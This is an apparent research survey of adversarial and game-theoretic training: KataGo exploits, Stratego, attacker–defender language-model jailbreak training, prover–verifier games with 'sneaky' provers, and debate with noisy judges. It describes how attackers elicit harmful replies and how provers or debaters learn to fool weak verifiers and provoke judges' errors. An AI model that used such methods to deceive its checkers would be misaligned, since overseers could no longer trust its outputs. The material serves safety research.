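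Later work has not changed this conclusion much. Ju and colleagues combined convolutional and transformer layers in one network. On openings that already contained a ring, the original adversary beat this network in 24% of games and a purely convolutional network in 70%. But they did not train a new adversary against the combined network, and KataGo's patch had also looked successful until someone trained a new adversary against it. Both networks learned 19 by 19 Go from human games, so the comparison does not test self-play either.

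KataGo's main run began switching to transformer networks in August 2026. The new networks are stronger, but the earlier vision transformer's losses give reason to doubt that changing the architecture alone removes the weakness. That month Ke Jie, an eight-time world champion, said on a livestream that people can still beat the top programs by deliberately playing moves that look senseless, even after giving them nine handicap stones, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026). His remark is not a controlled test, but it matches the earlier experiments.

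Another option is to train against more varied opponents. Policy-space response oracles (PSRO) keeps a growing pool of strategies and trains each new one to beat a mixture of the others. League training, which DeepMind used for the video game StarCraft II, also maintains a pool and includes players trained only to exploit the rest. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested both methods in another two-player game by freezing the trained players and training an exploiter against each. Players trained with these methods were generally harder to exploit than one trained without a learning opponent, but the exploiter eventually won more than half its games against every one of them, and none had come close to equilibrium.

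### Stratego, where the training aims at equilibrium

In Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces of different ranks and tries to capture the other's flag. A piece's rank stays hidden until the piece fights. A player who always used the same arrangement, or never bluffed, would give the ranks away, so good play has to be random, as in matching pennies. Plain self-play therefore risks circling through strategies without settling, as well as missing positions.

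Perolat, De Vylder and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, built the program DeepNash to deal with the circling. Its training uses regularisation, as in matching pennies, and updates the reference strategy each time play settles. During a game, DeepNash's network chooses every move directly, without searching ahead as KataGo does.

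DeepNash won at least 97% of its games against each of eight Stratego programs, none of which it had trained against. It also won 42 of 50 ranked games against expert human players on the online platform Gravon, which put it among the top three players there. Perolat and colleagues say their procedure converges empirically to an approximate equilibrium.

These win rates are strong evidence of skill, but they don't measure exploitability. A player who always throws rock beats everyone who favours scissors but loses every time to paper. Nobody can compute a best response to DeepNash, because Stratego's game tree is about 10¹⁷⁵ times larger than Go's, and human opponents are a poor substitute. Go players, including professionals, had trained with KataGo since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited its weaknesses before their adversaries did. Fifty games against people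 new to a program would be even less likely to reveal such a flaw.

Regularisation addresses the circling more directly than it addresses the positions that self-play misses. A player that randomises will reach more positions than one that always plays its highest-rated move, and Tseng and colleagues suggest that DeepNash's method might find and remove weaknesses like the ring attack. But DeepNash also learns from its own games, so positions that never arise in those games still contribute nothing to its gradient.

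Liar's Poker, a bluffing game about hidden digits, provides a more direct test of the same training method. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) used the method to train a program called Solly, then froze Solly at various stages and trained new opponents against it. The opponents won about 1 unit per round against an early version and about 0.25 against later ones. Self-play had made Solly much harder to exploit, but Solly had still not reached equilibrium.

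### Language models trained to attack and defend

A released language model faces the same sort of opponent as a frozen Go program. People and other programs can keep trying prompts until one gets the model to produce something harmful. Developers usually collect successful attacks and then train the model to resist them, so the defence always lags behind the attacks.

In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) train one model that alternates between attacker and defender. As the attacker, it writes a prompt meant to draw out a harmful reply, and as the defender, it answers that prompt. Another model judges the exchange and sets the rewards, and reinforcement learning updates the first model's weights for both roles.

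Their theorem is that if self-play reaches a Nash equilibrium, the defender gives a safe reply to every adversarial prompt. The reason is clear in a simplified version of the game, where the attacker scores 1 for an unsafe reply and 0 for a safe one, and the defender gets the negative of that score. The defender can hold any attacker to zero by refusing every request, so the attacker must average zero at equilibrium. Otherwise, the defender would gain by switching to refusing everything. If any prompt still had some chance of drawing an unsafe reply, the attacker would gain by always sending it, so no such prompt can exist at equilibrium.

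The argument also extends to approximate equilibria. If neither player could gain more than ε by switching strategies, the attacker's average score is at most ε, and no single prompt can score more than ε above that average. So the probability that any given prompt gets an unsafe reply is at most 2ε, or 2% when ε = 0.01.

This is a strong conclusion, and it needs strong assumptions:

- The two roles have exactly opposed rewards.
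- The defender has a safe reply available to every prompt.
- The attacker can choose any prompt, including ones that the attacking model would never think of.
- The judge correctly recognises unsafe replies.
- Neither side could gain from any change of strategy, including changes that gradient descent would not find.

The second assumption is easy to satisfy, since the defender can always refuse. But a model that refuses everything meets the theorem's definition of safety and is useless, so training methods have to reward helpfulness too. *MAGIC* (2026), for example, trains on an equal mix of harmful queries and harmless instructions. Once the defender's reward includes helpfulness, it is no longer exactly opposed to the attacker's reward unless the attacker's reward changes to match.

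Liu and colleagues report that their defender did 65.5% better on WildJailbreak, a benchmark of adversarial prompts, than one trained against a fixed attacker. Their attacker's prompts were 21.8% more diverse in meaning than those of an attacker trained against a fixed defender. These comparisons are good evidence that training against an opponent that adapts works better than training against a fixed one.

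Benchmark results don't show that training reached equilibrium, because a benchmark is a fixed set of prompts and the theorem concerns every possible prompt. The patched KataGo won all 50 games against the original adversary but was still easy to exploit. An attacker that stops finding successful prompts during training may have stopped exploring. That risk is greater when the attacker and defender share weights, since the attacker may then share the defender's blind spots, much like two copies of KataGo.

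*MAGIC* trains separate attacker and defender models in turn. It first teaches the attacker to write adversarial prompts, since an attacker that starts out harmless would give the defender nothing to learn from. It then freezes the attacker and trains the defender towards the best reply to each of the attacker's prompts. Next, the attacker learns to choose prompts that will succeed given how the defender responds. In the ideal version of this game, the defender has a best reply to every possible prompt. In practice, it learns best replies to the prompts that the current attacker writes, so prompts outside that set are like the Go positions that never come up in self-play.

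*Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) rejects the assumption of opposed rewards and argues that attackers and defenders have different goals that only partly conflict. If the defender answers with nonsense, for instance, the attacker has failed to get harmful information and the defender has failed to be useful. The method, AdvGame, therefore gives each model its own reward and its own weights.

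This describes the situation better, but the proof no longer applies. In the zero-sum game, the attacker gains from any reply that is bad for the defender, so it always has an incentive to elicit one. With separate rewards, an equilibrium rules out only the unsafe replies that the attacker would be rewarded for eliciting. For example, if the attacker earns a reward only when its prompt stays close to an assigned topic, the two models could be in equilibrium even if the defender gives unsafe replies on other topics.

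The best available check is the one that exposed KataGo, which is to freeze the defender and train or optimise a new attacker against it. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* reports that such adaptive attackers still succeed against its own models and against those of Liu and colleagues. At the equilibrium in Liu and colleagues' theorem, no prompt would draw an unsafe reply. These successes therefore mean either that training stopped short of that equilibrium or that one of the theorem's other assumptions failed, such as the judge's accuracy. If the attackers had failed, the models would have looked safer, but a stronger attacker might still have got through. (The same limitation affects exploitability tests in a safety argument for debate.)

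## Prover–verifier games, where a model learns to give proofs and another to check them

The theorem about safe replies in attacker–defender training assumes a judge that always recognises an unsafe reply. Prover–verifier games train the judge as well. *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang et al., 2021) proposed them as a way for a weak but trusted network to use the knowledge of a strong one that may be untrustworthy. The strong network, the prover, receives a yes-or-no problem and sends a message. The weak network, the verifier, receives both the problem and the message and answers yes or no. Training rewards the verifier for right answers and the prover whenever the verifier answers yes, even if that is wrong, so the two cooperate when the right answer is yes and compete when it is no.

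The safe equilibrium is one in which the verifier has two properties:

- Completeness: some prover can always convince the verifier when the right answer is yes.
- Soundness: no prover can convince the verifier when the right answer is no.

For example, a filled-in grid is a good proof that a sudoku has a solution. The verifier only has to check the rows, columns and boxes, and no prover can produce a valid grid for an impossible puzzle.

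### Who commits first

Suppose the right answer is yes for 60% of problems, and the prover can construct a valid proof for exactly those. The prover either sends proofs whenever it can or always sends noise. The verifier either checks the messages and accepts only valid proofs, or ignores them and accepts everything. In the table, the first number is the share of problems on which the prover gets a "yes", and the second is the share that the verifier gets right.

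| | Verifier checks | Verifier ignores messages |
|---|---|---|
| Prover sends proofs | 0.6, 1 | 1, 0.6 |
| Prover sends noise | 0, 0.4 | 1, 0.6 |

It is a Nash equilibrium for the prover to send proofs and the verifier to check them, but another is for the prover to send noise and the verifier to ignore it. If the prover sends noise, a verifier that starts checking rejects everything, and its accuracy falls from 60% to 40%. If the verifier ignores messages, the prover gains nothing by sending proofs. Peer prediction has the same kind of uninformative equilibrium.

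Let p be the probability that the prover sends proofs and c the probability that the verifier checks. Sending proofs raises the prover's payoff by 0.6c, and checking changes the verifier's payoff by 0.6p − 0.2. Under plain gradient ascent with equal step sizes, the players converge to the bad equilibrium whenever p + c starts below 1/3. This region covers only about 6% of starting points, but training is likely to start there because an untrained prover rarely sends a valid proof and an untrained verifier cannot recognise one.

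The outcome changes if one player commits first. A verifier that commits to checking gets every problem right, because the prover's best response is to send proofs. A prover that commits first does best by sending noise, because the verifier's best response is to accept everything.

Anil and colleagues analysed all eight possible orders of play, which also differ in when the players see the problem. They assumed that a complete and sound verifier exists.

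| Who chooses a strategy first | When the players see the problem | Is every complete and sound protocol an equilibrium? | Is every equilibrium complete and sound? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier | After the verifier has chosen | Yes | Yes |
| Both at once | After both have chosen | Yes | No |
| Prover | After both have chosen | No | No |
| Either, or both at once | Before the verifier chooses | No | No |

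The last row covers four of the eight orders. All four fail because a verifier that chooses its strategy after receiving the problem can pick "always say yes" or "always say no", whichever is right, and never learn to check anything.

The prover-first failure does not depend on "yes" being the more common answer. In Anil and colleagues' game, the prover's loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the verifier assigns to "yes". Suppose "yes" is the correct answer half the time. If informative messages lead the verifier to assign "yes" a probability of 99% when it is correct and 1% when it is not, the prover's average loss is 2.31. If the messages are noise and the verifier always assigns "yes" a probability of 50%, the loss is 0.69.

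### Whether gradient training found a sound protocol

Anil and colleagues proved that gradient descent can find a sound protocol in one very simple game. The verifier has to determine the value of a single bit, and the prover is trained to make it answer 1. The prover can send the message "1" only if the bit is 1 and "0" only if it is 0, but it can send a third, uninformative message in either case. The players reach the sound protocol from any start that gives every permitted message some probability, provided that both learn at the same time, the verifier learns much faster, and a little regularisation keeps the verifier's answers from becoming extreme.

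The players avoid the lock-in because the verifier can adjust its response to each message separately, so it can learn to accept "1" without rejecting everything else. If the prover sends "1" for half of the true cases and the uninformative message otherwise, only a third of the uninformative messages come from true cases. The verifier then accepts those messages a third of the time, so the prover does better by proving the remaining true cases too. When Anil and colleagues instead made the prover anticipate the verifier's response, gradient descent led it to send only uninformative messages.

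The harder task used 10-by-10 images, each containing one small blue or red plus sign. The prover saw the whole image and tried to convince the verifier that the plus was blue, while the verifier could look at only part of the image. The prover learned to send the location of the plus when it was blue. When the plus was red, the prover sent the location of the most convincing patch it could find, and the verifier learned to reject that patch.

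The researchers tested soundness by freezing the verifier and optimising a prover against it, much as others later did with the Go program KataGo. Every "yes" from the verifier was still correct. When they optimised the messages directly, 99% of its "yes" answers were correct. Attacks on a verifier trained with a fully cooperative prover succeeded every time.

To get these results, the researchers first trained the prover to classify the images, so that its early messages would carry information and the verifier would be less likely to ignore them. Training found a sound protocol but did not reliably stay there, as the verifier's performance fluctuated throughout. The reported figures come from the best checkpoint of the best of four runs.

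### Verifiers that make mistakes

Hammond and Adam-Day (2024) showed in *Neural Interactive Proofs* that the guarantee for verifier-first play can fail once verifiers make errors. They call a protocol valid if the verifier's chance of rejecting the worst true case, plus its chance of accepting the worst false case against the most deceptive prover, is less than 1. In their counterexample, a valid protocol is not an equilibrium and the equilibrium is not valid. This happens because Anil and colleagues' losses are averages, so a verifier can lower its loss by becoming less reliable on rare problems to improve on common ones.

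Hammond and Adam-Day fixed the result by basing the losses on the worst true case and the worst false case, and by letting the players exchange several messages. In this game, a protocol is valid exactly when it is an approximate equilibrium with the verifier moving first.

Finding that equilibrium by gradient descent is harder than ordinary training. The verifier's gradient has to account for how the prover would respond to a change in the verifier, which requires inverting a matrix with a row and a column for every weight in the prover. Replacing the inverse with a step size gives the LOLA update, which may not converge. A learner that sees only samples also cannot find the worst case over all possible problems.

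### Helpful and sneaky language models

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) were the first to train large language models on this kind of game, in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*. They wanted people to be able to check the models' solutions to school mathematics problems. A model trained only to get the right answer became accurate, but its solutions were eventually largely unintelligible. Contractors who had 45 seconds to judge each solution made more mistakes than they did with solutions the model wrote before this training.

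In their version, the prover writes a full solution, and the verifier scores how likely it is to be correct. One model plays two provers, depending on its prompt. The helpful prover aims for solutions that are correct and convincing, and the sneaky prover for ones that are wrong and convincing. Each round has two phases:

1. The verifier learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, using solutions written by the original model and by the provers from earlier rounds.
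2. The verifier is frozen, and reinforcement learning trains both provers against it.

Kirchner and colleagues proved that the verifier-first equilibria of an idealised version of the game are exactly the complete and sound protocols. Their proof assumes that the provers can choose any solution to any problem, and the researchers say they cannot guarantee finding such an equilibrium efficiently with neural networks.

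In the main run, the verifier had about a thousandth of the prover's pretraining compute. Over the rounds, the sneaky prover needed more and more training steps to fool the verifier. The helpful prover's accuracy rose, and contractors judged its solutions faster and more accurately. By the end, its solutions were as easy to check as the original model's and were correct much more often. The sneaky prover's mistakes became subtler, and contractors caught fewer of them, although that comparison comes from a pilot study with design flaws.

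A verifier with a ten-thousandth of the prover's compute made training unstable and produced weak provers. A verifier as large as the prover did not become more robust over the rounds, perhaps because a prover similar to the verifier can more easily predict its mistakes. The researchers could not rule out that poorly chosen training settings caused either result.

Training also went worse with the reward that best matched the theorem than with one that departed from it. Under the matching reward, the helpful prover earned a bonus for being convincing only if its solution was correct, and the sneaky prover only if its solution was wrong. The two provers quickly adopted different styles, and Kirchner and colleagues suspect that the verifier learned to recognise the styles instead of the errors.

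The reward that worked better gave the same penalty to every solution that was less convincing than average, whether or not it suited the prover's role. With this reward, a tiny classifier could tell the two provers apart almost perfectly by the end of the first round, but did little better than chance in the last round. How well the verifier learned depended on whether the reward kept the provers' styles apart or brought them together, a difference that a proof about equilibria does not capture.

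### What happens without an adversary

*Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training* (Park, Cho and Lee, 2026) studies a system with the opposite weakness, a checker that rejects too much. A searcher collects documents, and a generator either answers from them or abstains if they seem insufficient. Training can make the generator abstain too often, because abstaining correctly is easier than answering correctly.

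They solved a simplified version of this game exactly. The generator commits to a threshold θ between 0 and 1 and answers only if the difficulty of using the evidence is at most θ. A helpful searcher then provides sufficient evidence that the generator will accept, and a sneaky searcher provides sufficient evidence that it will reject. If choices are tied, the helpful searcher picks the easiest evidence, with difficulty 0, and the sneaky one picks the hardest, with difficulty 1.

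Let α, β and γ be the weights on insufficient evidence, the helpful searcher's evidence and the sneaky searcher's evidence. The generator should abstain on insufficient evidence but wrongly answers a share θ of those cases. For any threshold below 1, its score is therefore α(1 − θ) + β, which is highest at θ = 0. At θ = 1, the score is β + γc, where c is the chance of answering correctly from the hardest evidence.

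The equilibrium threshold is 1 if γc is greater than α, and 0 if it is smaller. For example, with α = 0.3, γ = 0.5 and c = 0.8, γc is 0.4, which is greater than α, so the generator answers everything. Without the sneaky searcher, γ is 0, so the threshold is always 0. The generator answers only from the easiest evidence, the helpful searcher supplies it, and neither can gain by changing.

This shows that cooperation alone can leave a checker with nothing to learn. Adding the adversary to this model replaces one extreme equilibrium with the other, in which the generator has a threshold of 1 and so never abstains, even when the evidence is insufficient.

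Park and colleagues approximated a sneaky searcher by adding irrelevant passages to sufficient evidence, rather than training one. Leaving out these passages lowered average accuracy on seven question-answering benchmarks from 47.2% to 44.6%. They do not prove that the full training process converges.

### The accuracy lost to legibility

Kirchner and colleagues' helpful prover was easier to check than the model trained only for correctness, but less accurate. They call this loss of accuracy a legibility tax. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put the helpful prover's accuracy at 60% and the other model's at 80%.

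Kirchner and colleagues suggested using one model to solve the problem and another to explain the solution. Kim and Lee built a game around this idea. They first train a solver for correctness and freeze it. A faithful translator then rewrites the solver's solution in a checkable form without changing the answer, and a sneaky translator, which is told the right answer, writes convincing arguments for wrong ones. In the idealised verifier-first game, the equilibria are exactly those in which the translator keeps the solver's answer and the verifier is complete and sound.

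The solver and translators started from Llama-2-7B, an open model from Meta, and the verifier from a smaller Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters. The table shows accuracy on 1,024 school mathematics problems.

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Base model | 9.6% |
| Solver trained for correctness | 57.0% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
| Prover from the ordinary game | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so the loss of accuracy almost disappeared. But this would also happen if the translator copied the solver's text. The method removes the legibility tax only if the translations are easier to check, which Kim and Lee did not test with people. They observed that the translations generally became shorter and more structured, and that the sneaky translator needed more steps to fool the verifier in the second round than in the first, but they reported only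 two rounds. They also noted that the ordinary prover could not reason before writing its proof, which may explain much of its low score.

### Restarting from the same weights

Kirchner and colleagues restart their models from the same initial weights in every round, as do Kim and Lee. Only the outputs of earlier provers or translators carry over, as training data for the next verifier. The procedure is therefore a series of separate training runs, so the theorems about continuous gradient play do not describe it directly.

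One advantage of restarting is that each side trains against a frozen opponent within each phase, so the two cannot cycle as they do in matching pennies. Another is that if a prover collapses into noise, its damaged weights don't carry over to the next round. The verifier could still forget tricks it saw in earlier rounds, but the stored solutions help prevent this, much as games from earlier rounds did in KataGo's arms race.

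Convergence here means that newly trained provers no longer produce anything that would change the next verifier. Even then, the verifier may be robust only against provers that training can reach from the initial weights in the allotted number of steps. As the verifier improves, successful attacks take longer to find. Once they take longer than a round allows, training will appear to have converged whether or not the verifier is sound.

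Kirchner and colleagues tested robustness by training separate sneaky provers against verifiers of different sizes. After the first round, none of these provers fooled a verifier that had a hundredth of the prover's compute within 8,000 steps. This is good evidence that attacks became harder, but not that the verifier was sound.

Training the verifier first in each round does not make it the leader in a Stackelberg game, because the verifier learns from solutions that earlier provers wrote instead of anticipating new ones.

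Resetting the weights does not remove biases in the stored data either. Hammond and Adam-Day saw this when they trained GPT-4o provers and smaller GPT-4o-mini verifiers to judge whether programs met their specifications. In each of eight rounds, they fine-tuned the original models again on all earlier conversations in which the verifier had been right. Verifiers that accepted few programs at the start came to accept even fewer, both in debate and when working alone. Hammond and Adam-Day reduced the problem by replacing some of the verifier's decisions with the correct answer, less often as training went on.

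### Comparing the protocols

Hammond and Adam-Day also compared several games on the same tasks. In theory, the games differ greatly in which problems they let a weak verifier solve with the help of unlimited provers:

| Game | Provers | Problems the verifier can solve |
|---|---|---|
| Anil and colleagues' single message | 1 | NP: a "yes" has a short proof that is quick to check |
| Debate | 2, opposed | PSPACE |
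| Questioning one prover | 1 | PSPACE |
| Questioning two provers separately | 2, cooperating | NEXP: a "yes" may need an exponentially long proof |

These rankings did not predict what the networks learned. In one task, the verifier had to decide whether two small graphs were the same apart from the labelling of their points. Questioning one prover led to almost perfect accuracy. The other three games brought no improvement, so questioning two provers, the most powerful game in theory, did no better than a single message. A simple method for this task is to pick a point in one graph and ask the prover for its match in the other. A verifier that cannot ask questions cannot use this method, and Hammond and Adam-Day think that a second prover made it harder to learn.

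On the programming task, every game improved modestly on a verifier trained alone, and the two questioning games gained most, at about 11%. Correcting some of the verifier's decisions during training raised average accuracy in some games and lowered it in others. In every game, correcting these decisions also reduced the share of programs that the verifier misjudged in all ten attempts. Debate did particularly well on this measure.

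## Debate before an unknown judge, and what the debaters can learn

The judge in debate usually stays fixed, unlike the verifier in prover–verifier games, which learns alongside the provers. The debaters have to find out by trial which answers and arguments the judge accepts. Lechner and colleagues find this learning missing from most theory of debate, which assumes that both debaters can predict the judge's verdicts. In such theory the right answer is the one that wins under best play, so debaters who knew the judge completely would already know every right answer.

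They also doubt the PSPACE theorem's suggestion that an AI system's advantage over its judge will mainly be computing power. No physical computer is likely to solve the worst cases of such hard problems. When AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, appears to solve one, it has probably learned regularities in the cases that nature produces. If so, a theory of debate should account for the errors debaters make while learning.

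### Debate as a learning problem

Their model is a series of T rounds. In each round:

1. The environment poses a question.
2. The proposer states a label, 0 or 1.
3. The proposer and the responder take turns giving arguments, the proposer for the label and the responder against it.
4. The judge announces a verdict, 0 or 1, which both debaters see.
5. The environment records the true label but does not reveal it.

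In the model, each question has exactly one true label, which is the label the proposer can defend against every possible reply. The debaters know the class of possible judges but not which judge they face.

A mistake is a round in which the proposed label is false, but the debaters learn only who won. The proposer wins if the verdict matches its label, and otherwise the responder wins. So the proposer can win with a false label if the responder misses the reply that would have refuted it, or lose with a true label because it argued badly.

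Regret is defined differently here than in no-regret learning. A round is irrefutable if the proposer picks the true label and arguments that no reply can defeat. The responder's regret is the number of rounds it loses minus the number of irrefutable rounds, which it could not have won. The proposer could in principle win every round, so its regret is its number of losses. One debater loses each round, so the two regrets add up to the number of rounds that are not irrefutable. Every mistake falls in one of those rounds. The number of mistakes is therefore at most the sum of the two regrets, so debaters who keep their regret low must be mostly right.

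### How a wrong answer locks in

Lechner and colleagues use a small example to show that the usual objective, minimising losses, has no such guarantee. The same question comes up in every round, and the proposer has two possible arguments. One is decisive, meaning that the judge announces the true label whatever the responder replies. The other is empty, meaning that the judge announces whichever label the responder's reply supports. The debaters know all this, but not which label is true or which argument is decisive.

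| Proposer's choice | If the responder agrees | If the responder contradicts |
|---|---|---|
| True label, decisive argument | Proposer wins | Proposer wins |
| True label, empty argument | Proposer wins | Proposer loses |
| False label, decisive argument | Proposer loses | Proposer loses |
| False label, empty argument | Proposer wins | Proposer loses |

A sensible proposer picks one of the four combinations at random, keeps it until it loses, and then picks at random from those it hasn't tried. This strategy loses at most 1.5 rounds on average, however long the debates go on, and no other strategy has a better worst case.

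The responder's worst case is a proposer that happens to know the true label and the decisive argument. Against that proposer, the responder loses all T rounds whatever it does. All its strategies, including agreeing with the proposer every time, therefore have the same worst-case loss.

If the responder always agrees, a proposer that starts with the false label and the empty argument wins the first round and never changes. This happens a quarter of the time, so the expected number of mistakes is at least T/4. The actual number is slightly more than T/3, because a proposer that starts with the false label and the decisive argument loses once and may then switch to the empty argument while keeping the false label. The proposer's record still looks excellent, because it loses only 1/4 times on average over the whole run.

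A responder that minimises regret always contradicts. The proposer then loses with every combination except the right one, and tries an average of 1.5 wrong ones before finding it. Lechner and colleagues therefore put the expected number of mistakes at no more than 1.5. The exact number is 1, because one of the three wrong combinations still has the true label.

### Whether training would produce such a responder

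The responder that always agrees passes up rounds it could win. Contradicting is never worse and is better whenever the proposer uses the empty argument. The two strategies are equal only when judged solely by their worst case. Debate training normally rewards the responder for each win, so it favours contradicting.

The locked-in state is not a Nash equilibrium of the debate either, because the responder would gain by changing its reply. In every equilibrium before this judge, the proposer gives the true label with the decisive argument. All the equilibria in this example are therefore safe, but training with a poorly chosen objective still fails to reach them.

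The trap is also fragile. If the responder contradicts in just 1% of rounds, a proposer stuck on the false label loses after about 100 rounds on average and abandons it. A policy gradient would raise that 1%, since the responder wins those rounds by contradicting and would have lost them by agreeing.

Trained debaters behave roughly this way. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model both to solve mathematics problems and to criticise the solutions. They rewarded the critic when a weaker model rejected a solution. The critic often conceded early in training but rarely did later, even when its prompt told it to confirm correct solutions.

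A responder that cannot find the refutation is a more realistic danger than one that declines to use it. The responder in the example has only two possible replies, whereas the untrained responder in the grid debate had a thousand. Regret would measure the missed chances to refute, but nobody can calculate it during training without knowing which rounds were irrefutable.

### Opponents and cooperators

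A second example is meant to show that opposed debaters can fail even when they minimise regret. One special question has an unknown answer, which the judge announces whatever the debaters argue. All the other questions have the answer 0. For each of these, the proposer has two arguments, only one of which withstands any reply, and which one it is varies by question.

Debaters who cooperate to find the truth make at most one mistake. They answer 0 to every ordinary question, guess once on the special question and remember the verdict.

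An opposed proposer is rewarded for winning, and on an unfamiliar ordinary question it cannot predict which argument will hold up. A good responder beats it half the time, even though the proposer's label is right, so no proposer can guarantee an average of fewer than T/2 losses in the worst case. A proposer that makes a new random guess each time the special question comes up has the same worst case, so it counts as optimal. If every question is the special one, this proposer makes T/2 mistakes on average, even though it receives the right answer in every round.

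The theorem shows only that some optimal adversarial debaters fail, which is weaker than Lechner and colleagues' description of the case as one where learning is impossible for them. Other optimal adversarial debaters do as well as cooperators. A proposer that remembers the verdict on the special question has the same worst-case regret as one that fails, and it makes at most one mistake. As in the first example, the failure depends on a tie that a reward for each win would break.

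Cooperation is also difficult to reward in practice. The cooperative learner in the theory minimises mistakes, but the judge's verdicts do not show when a mistake has occurred. *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2025) defines a cooperative objective as the information that a debater's message adds about the true answer, which also cannot be calculated without knowing that answer. The researchers avoided the problem by prompting existing models to cooperate instead of training them.

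Averaged over six pairs of models, their cooperative format was the only one that beat the stronger debater working alone on tests of finding errors in another model's output. Competitive debate lost between 14 and 45 points on four of the pairs, on a 100-point score that gives most weight to finding the errors. They also proved that competitive debate always has an equilibrium in which the messages give the judge no information. The proof treats arguments as cheap talk, so it applies to a judge who has only the debaters' word, not to one who can check a disputed cell of the grid.

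Kenton and colleagues used an answer key to train a critic towards the truth. When they rewarded the critic for classifying fixed solutions as correct or incorrect, it learned to do this accurately. When they rewarded it for convincing the judge of the correct verdict, it improved only slowly, possibly because the judge was noisy or hard to sway. In Lechner and colleagues' model, too, a debater can know the right label without knowing which argument will persuade a particular judge.

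### The debate learning dimension

For cooperating debaters, Lechner and colleagues found an exact measure of how hard a class of judges is to learn, called the debate learning dimension. It is the largest number of mistakes an adversary can force the debaters to make. The adversary chooses each question and each verdict as it goes along, but at least one judge in the class must be one who would have given all the verdicts so far. After the last round, the adversary picks the truth that gives the debaters the most mistakes, again among those consistent with the verdicts.

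The contest can be represented as a tree. Each node holds a question and the previous round's verdict, and each branch from it is a possible choice of label and arguments. The debaters look for the path with the fewest mistakes. They never see the true labels, so they can't be sure which of their past choices were mistakes. For each judge that is still possible, they must therefore count the mistakes they would have made if that judge were the real one. In ordinary online learning, the learner sees the right label after each guess, so past mistakes are known and only future ones matter.

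The main theorem is that the best deterministic learner's worst-case number of mistakes equals the dimension, so if the dimension is infinite, no deterministic learner has a finite limit on its mistakes.

With one class of judges, debaters make mistakes while they search for an argument that may not exist. There is a single question and 4d possible arguments. Either the true label is 0 and the judge always announces 0, or the true label is 1 and the judge announces 1 whenever either debater uses one special argument. Cooperating debaters can test two arguments a round, so they need 2d rounds to test them all. Until they find the special argument or finish testing, they cannot tell which label is true. If they alternate between 0 and 1 over those 2d rounds, they make exactly d mistakes, and no deterministic strategy has a better worst case. The dimension is therefore d. If the environment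 revealed the true label after each round, they would need to make at most one mistake.

The optimal learner keeps track of every judge that might be the real one, which would be infeasible when the judge is a human or a language model. The dimension therefore limits what any deterministic learner can guarantee, but it doesn't predict how well gradient descent will do. A network may make far more mistakes than the dimension because it searches badly, or far fewer because real questions don't come from an adversary.

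### When the judge gives wrong verdicts

If up to k verdicts can be wrong, the judge in the class with 4d arguments might announce 0 even though a debater has used the special argument. The debaters then have to try each argument k + 1 times before they can rule it out, which takes 2d(k + 1) rounds. Either label could be true throughout those rounds, and for one of the two a deterministic learner will have been wrong in at least half of them. With d = 10, allowing five wrong verdicts raises the number of mistakes an adversary can force from 10 to at least 60.

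Lechner and colleagues proved that for every d there is a class of judges with debate dimension d on which every learner, even a randomised one, makes at least some constant multiple of kd mistakes. In ordinary online learning, the number of mistakes grows much more slowly. The counterpart to the debate dimension there is the Littlestone dimension L, the number of mistakes an adversary can force when the learner sees the true labels. Filmus, Hanneke and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Prediction Using Expert Advice and Randomized Littlestone Dimension*, showed that with k wrong labels the best randomised learner makes k mistakes plus a term proportional to √(kL) + L. If L is 10 and k is 1,000, the total is 1,000 plus some multiple of 110. In debate, with d also 10 and the same k, the total can be some multiple of 10,000.

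The difference matters most over long runs. If 1% of labels are wrong in ordinary online learning, the learner's error rate approaches 1%. In the debate example with d = 50, there are 200 arguments, so in 100 rounds the debaters can try each only once. An adversary allowed to corrupt one verdict in a hundred can therefore keep every verdict at 0, whichever label is true. A deterministic learner can then be wrong half the time for as long as the debates continue.

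In another example, the debaters do not have to search for a rare argument. Every question has the same label, and for each question three of the four possible pairs of arguments lead the judge to announce that label. Debaters who argue at random and propose the most common verdict so far make fewer than nine mistakes on average, however many rounds they play. But if a random third of the verdicts are replaced with the false label, the judge announces the true one with probability 2/3 × 3/4 = 1/2. The verdicts then carry no information about the label, and the debaters are wrong in half of all rounds.

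The damage is at most proportional to kd, because one method makes at most 16kd mistakes on average. The debaters run 4k copies of the optimal learner and propose the label that most copies favour. Each round, one copy drawn at random chooses the arguments and learns from the verdict. At most k copies ever receive a wrong verdict. The others each make at most d mistakes in the rounds when they are drawn, so together they make at most 4kd. Whenever the majority is wrong, at least 2k copies are wrong, and at least k of those have received only correct verdicts. The chance of drawing one of these copies is at least one in four, and each time this happens, its mistake counts towards the 4kd. The majority is therefore wrong at most 16kd times on average.

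This fragility can arise even when labels aren't hidden and the learner always finds out when it was wrong. *Discriminative Feature Feedback with General Teacher Classes* (Bar Oz, Lechner and Sabato, 2025) studies a learner that justifies each prediction by pointing to an earlier example, such as a known zebra. If the prediction is wrong, a teacher gives the correct label and a feature that separates the two cases, such as the absence of stripes. Some classes of teachers are easy to learn from when they make no errors, but when they do make errors, no method brings the learner's error rate down to the teacher's. For other classes, such methods exist.

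These lower bounds assume that the errors fall where they do the most harm. Debaters trained to win learn to provoke a real judge's errors, so those errors are not random, even though no adversary places them. Experiments with weaker judges measure how often the debaters succeed. A judge with a permanent blind spot could also err in far more rounds than any fixed k allows.

### No-regret debate with an oracle

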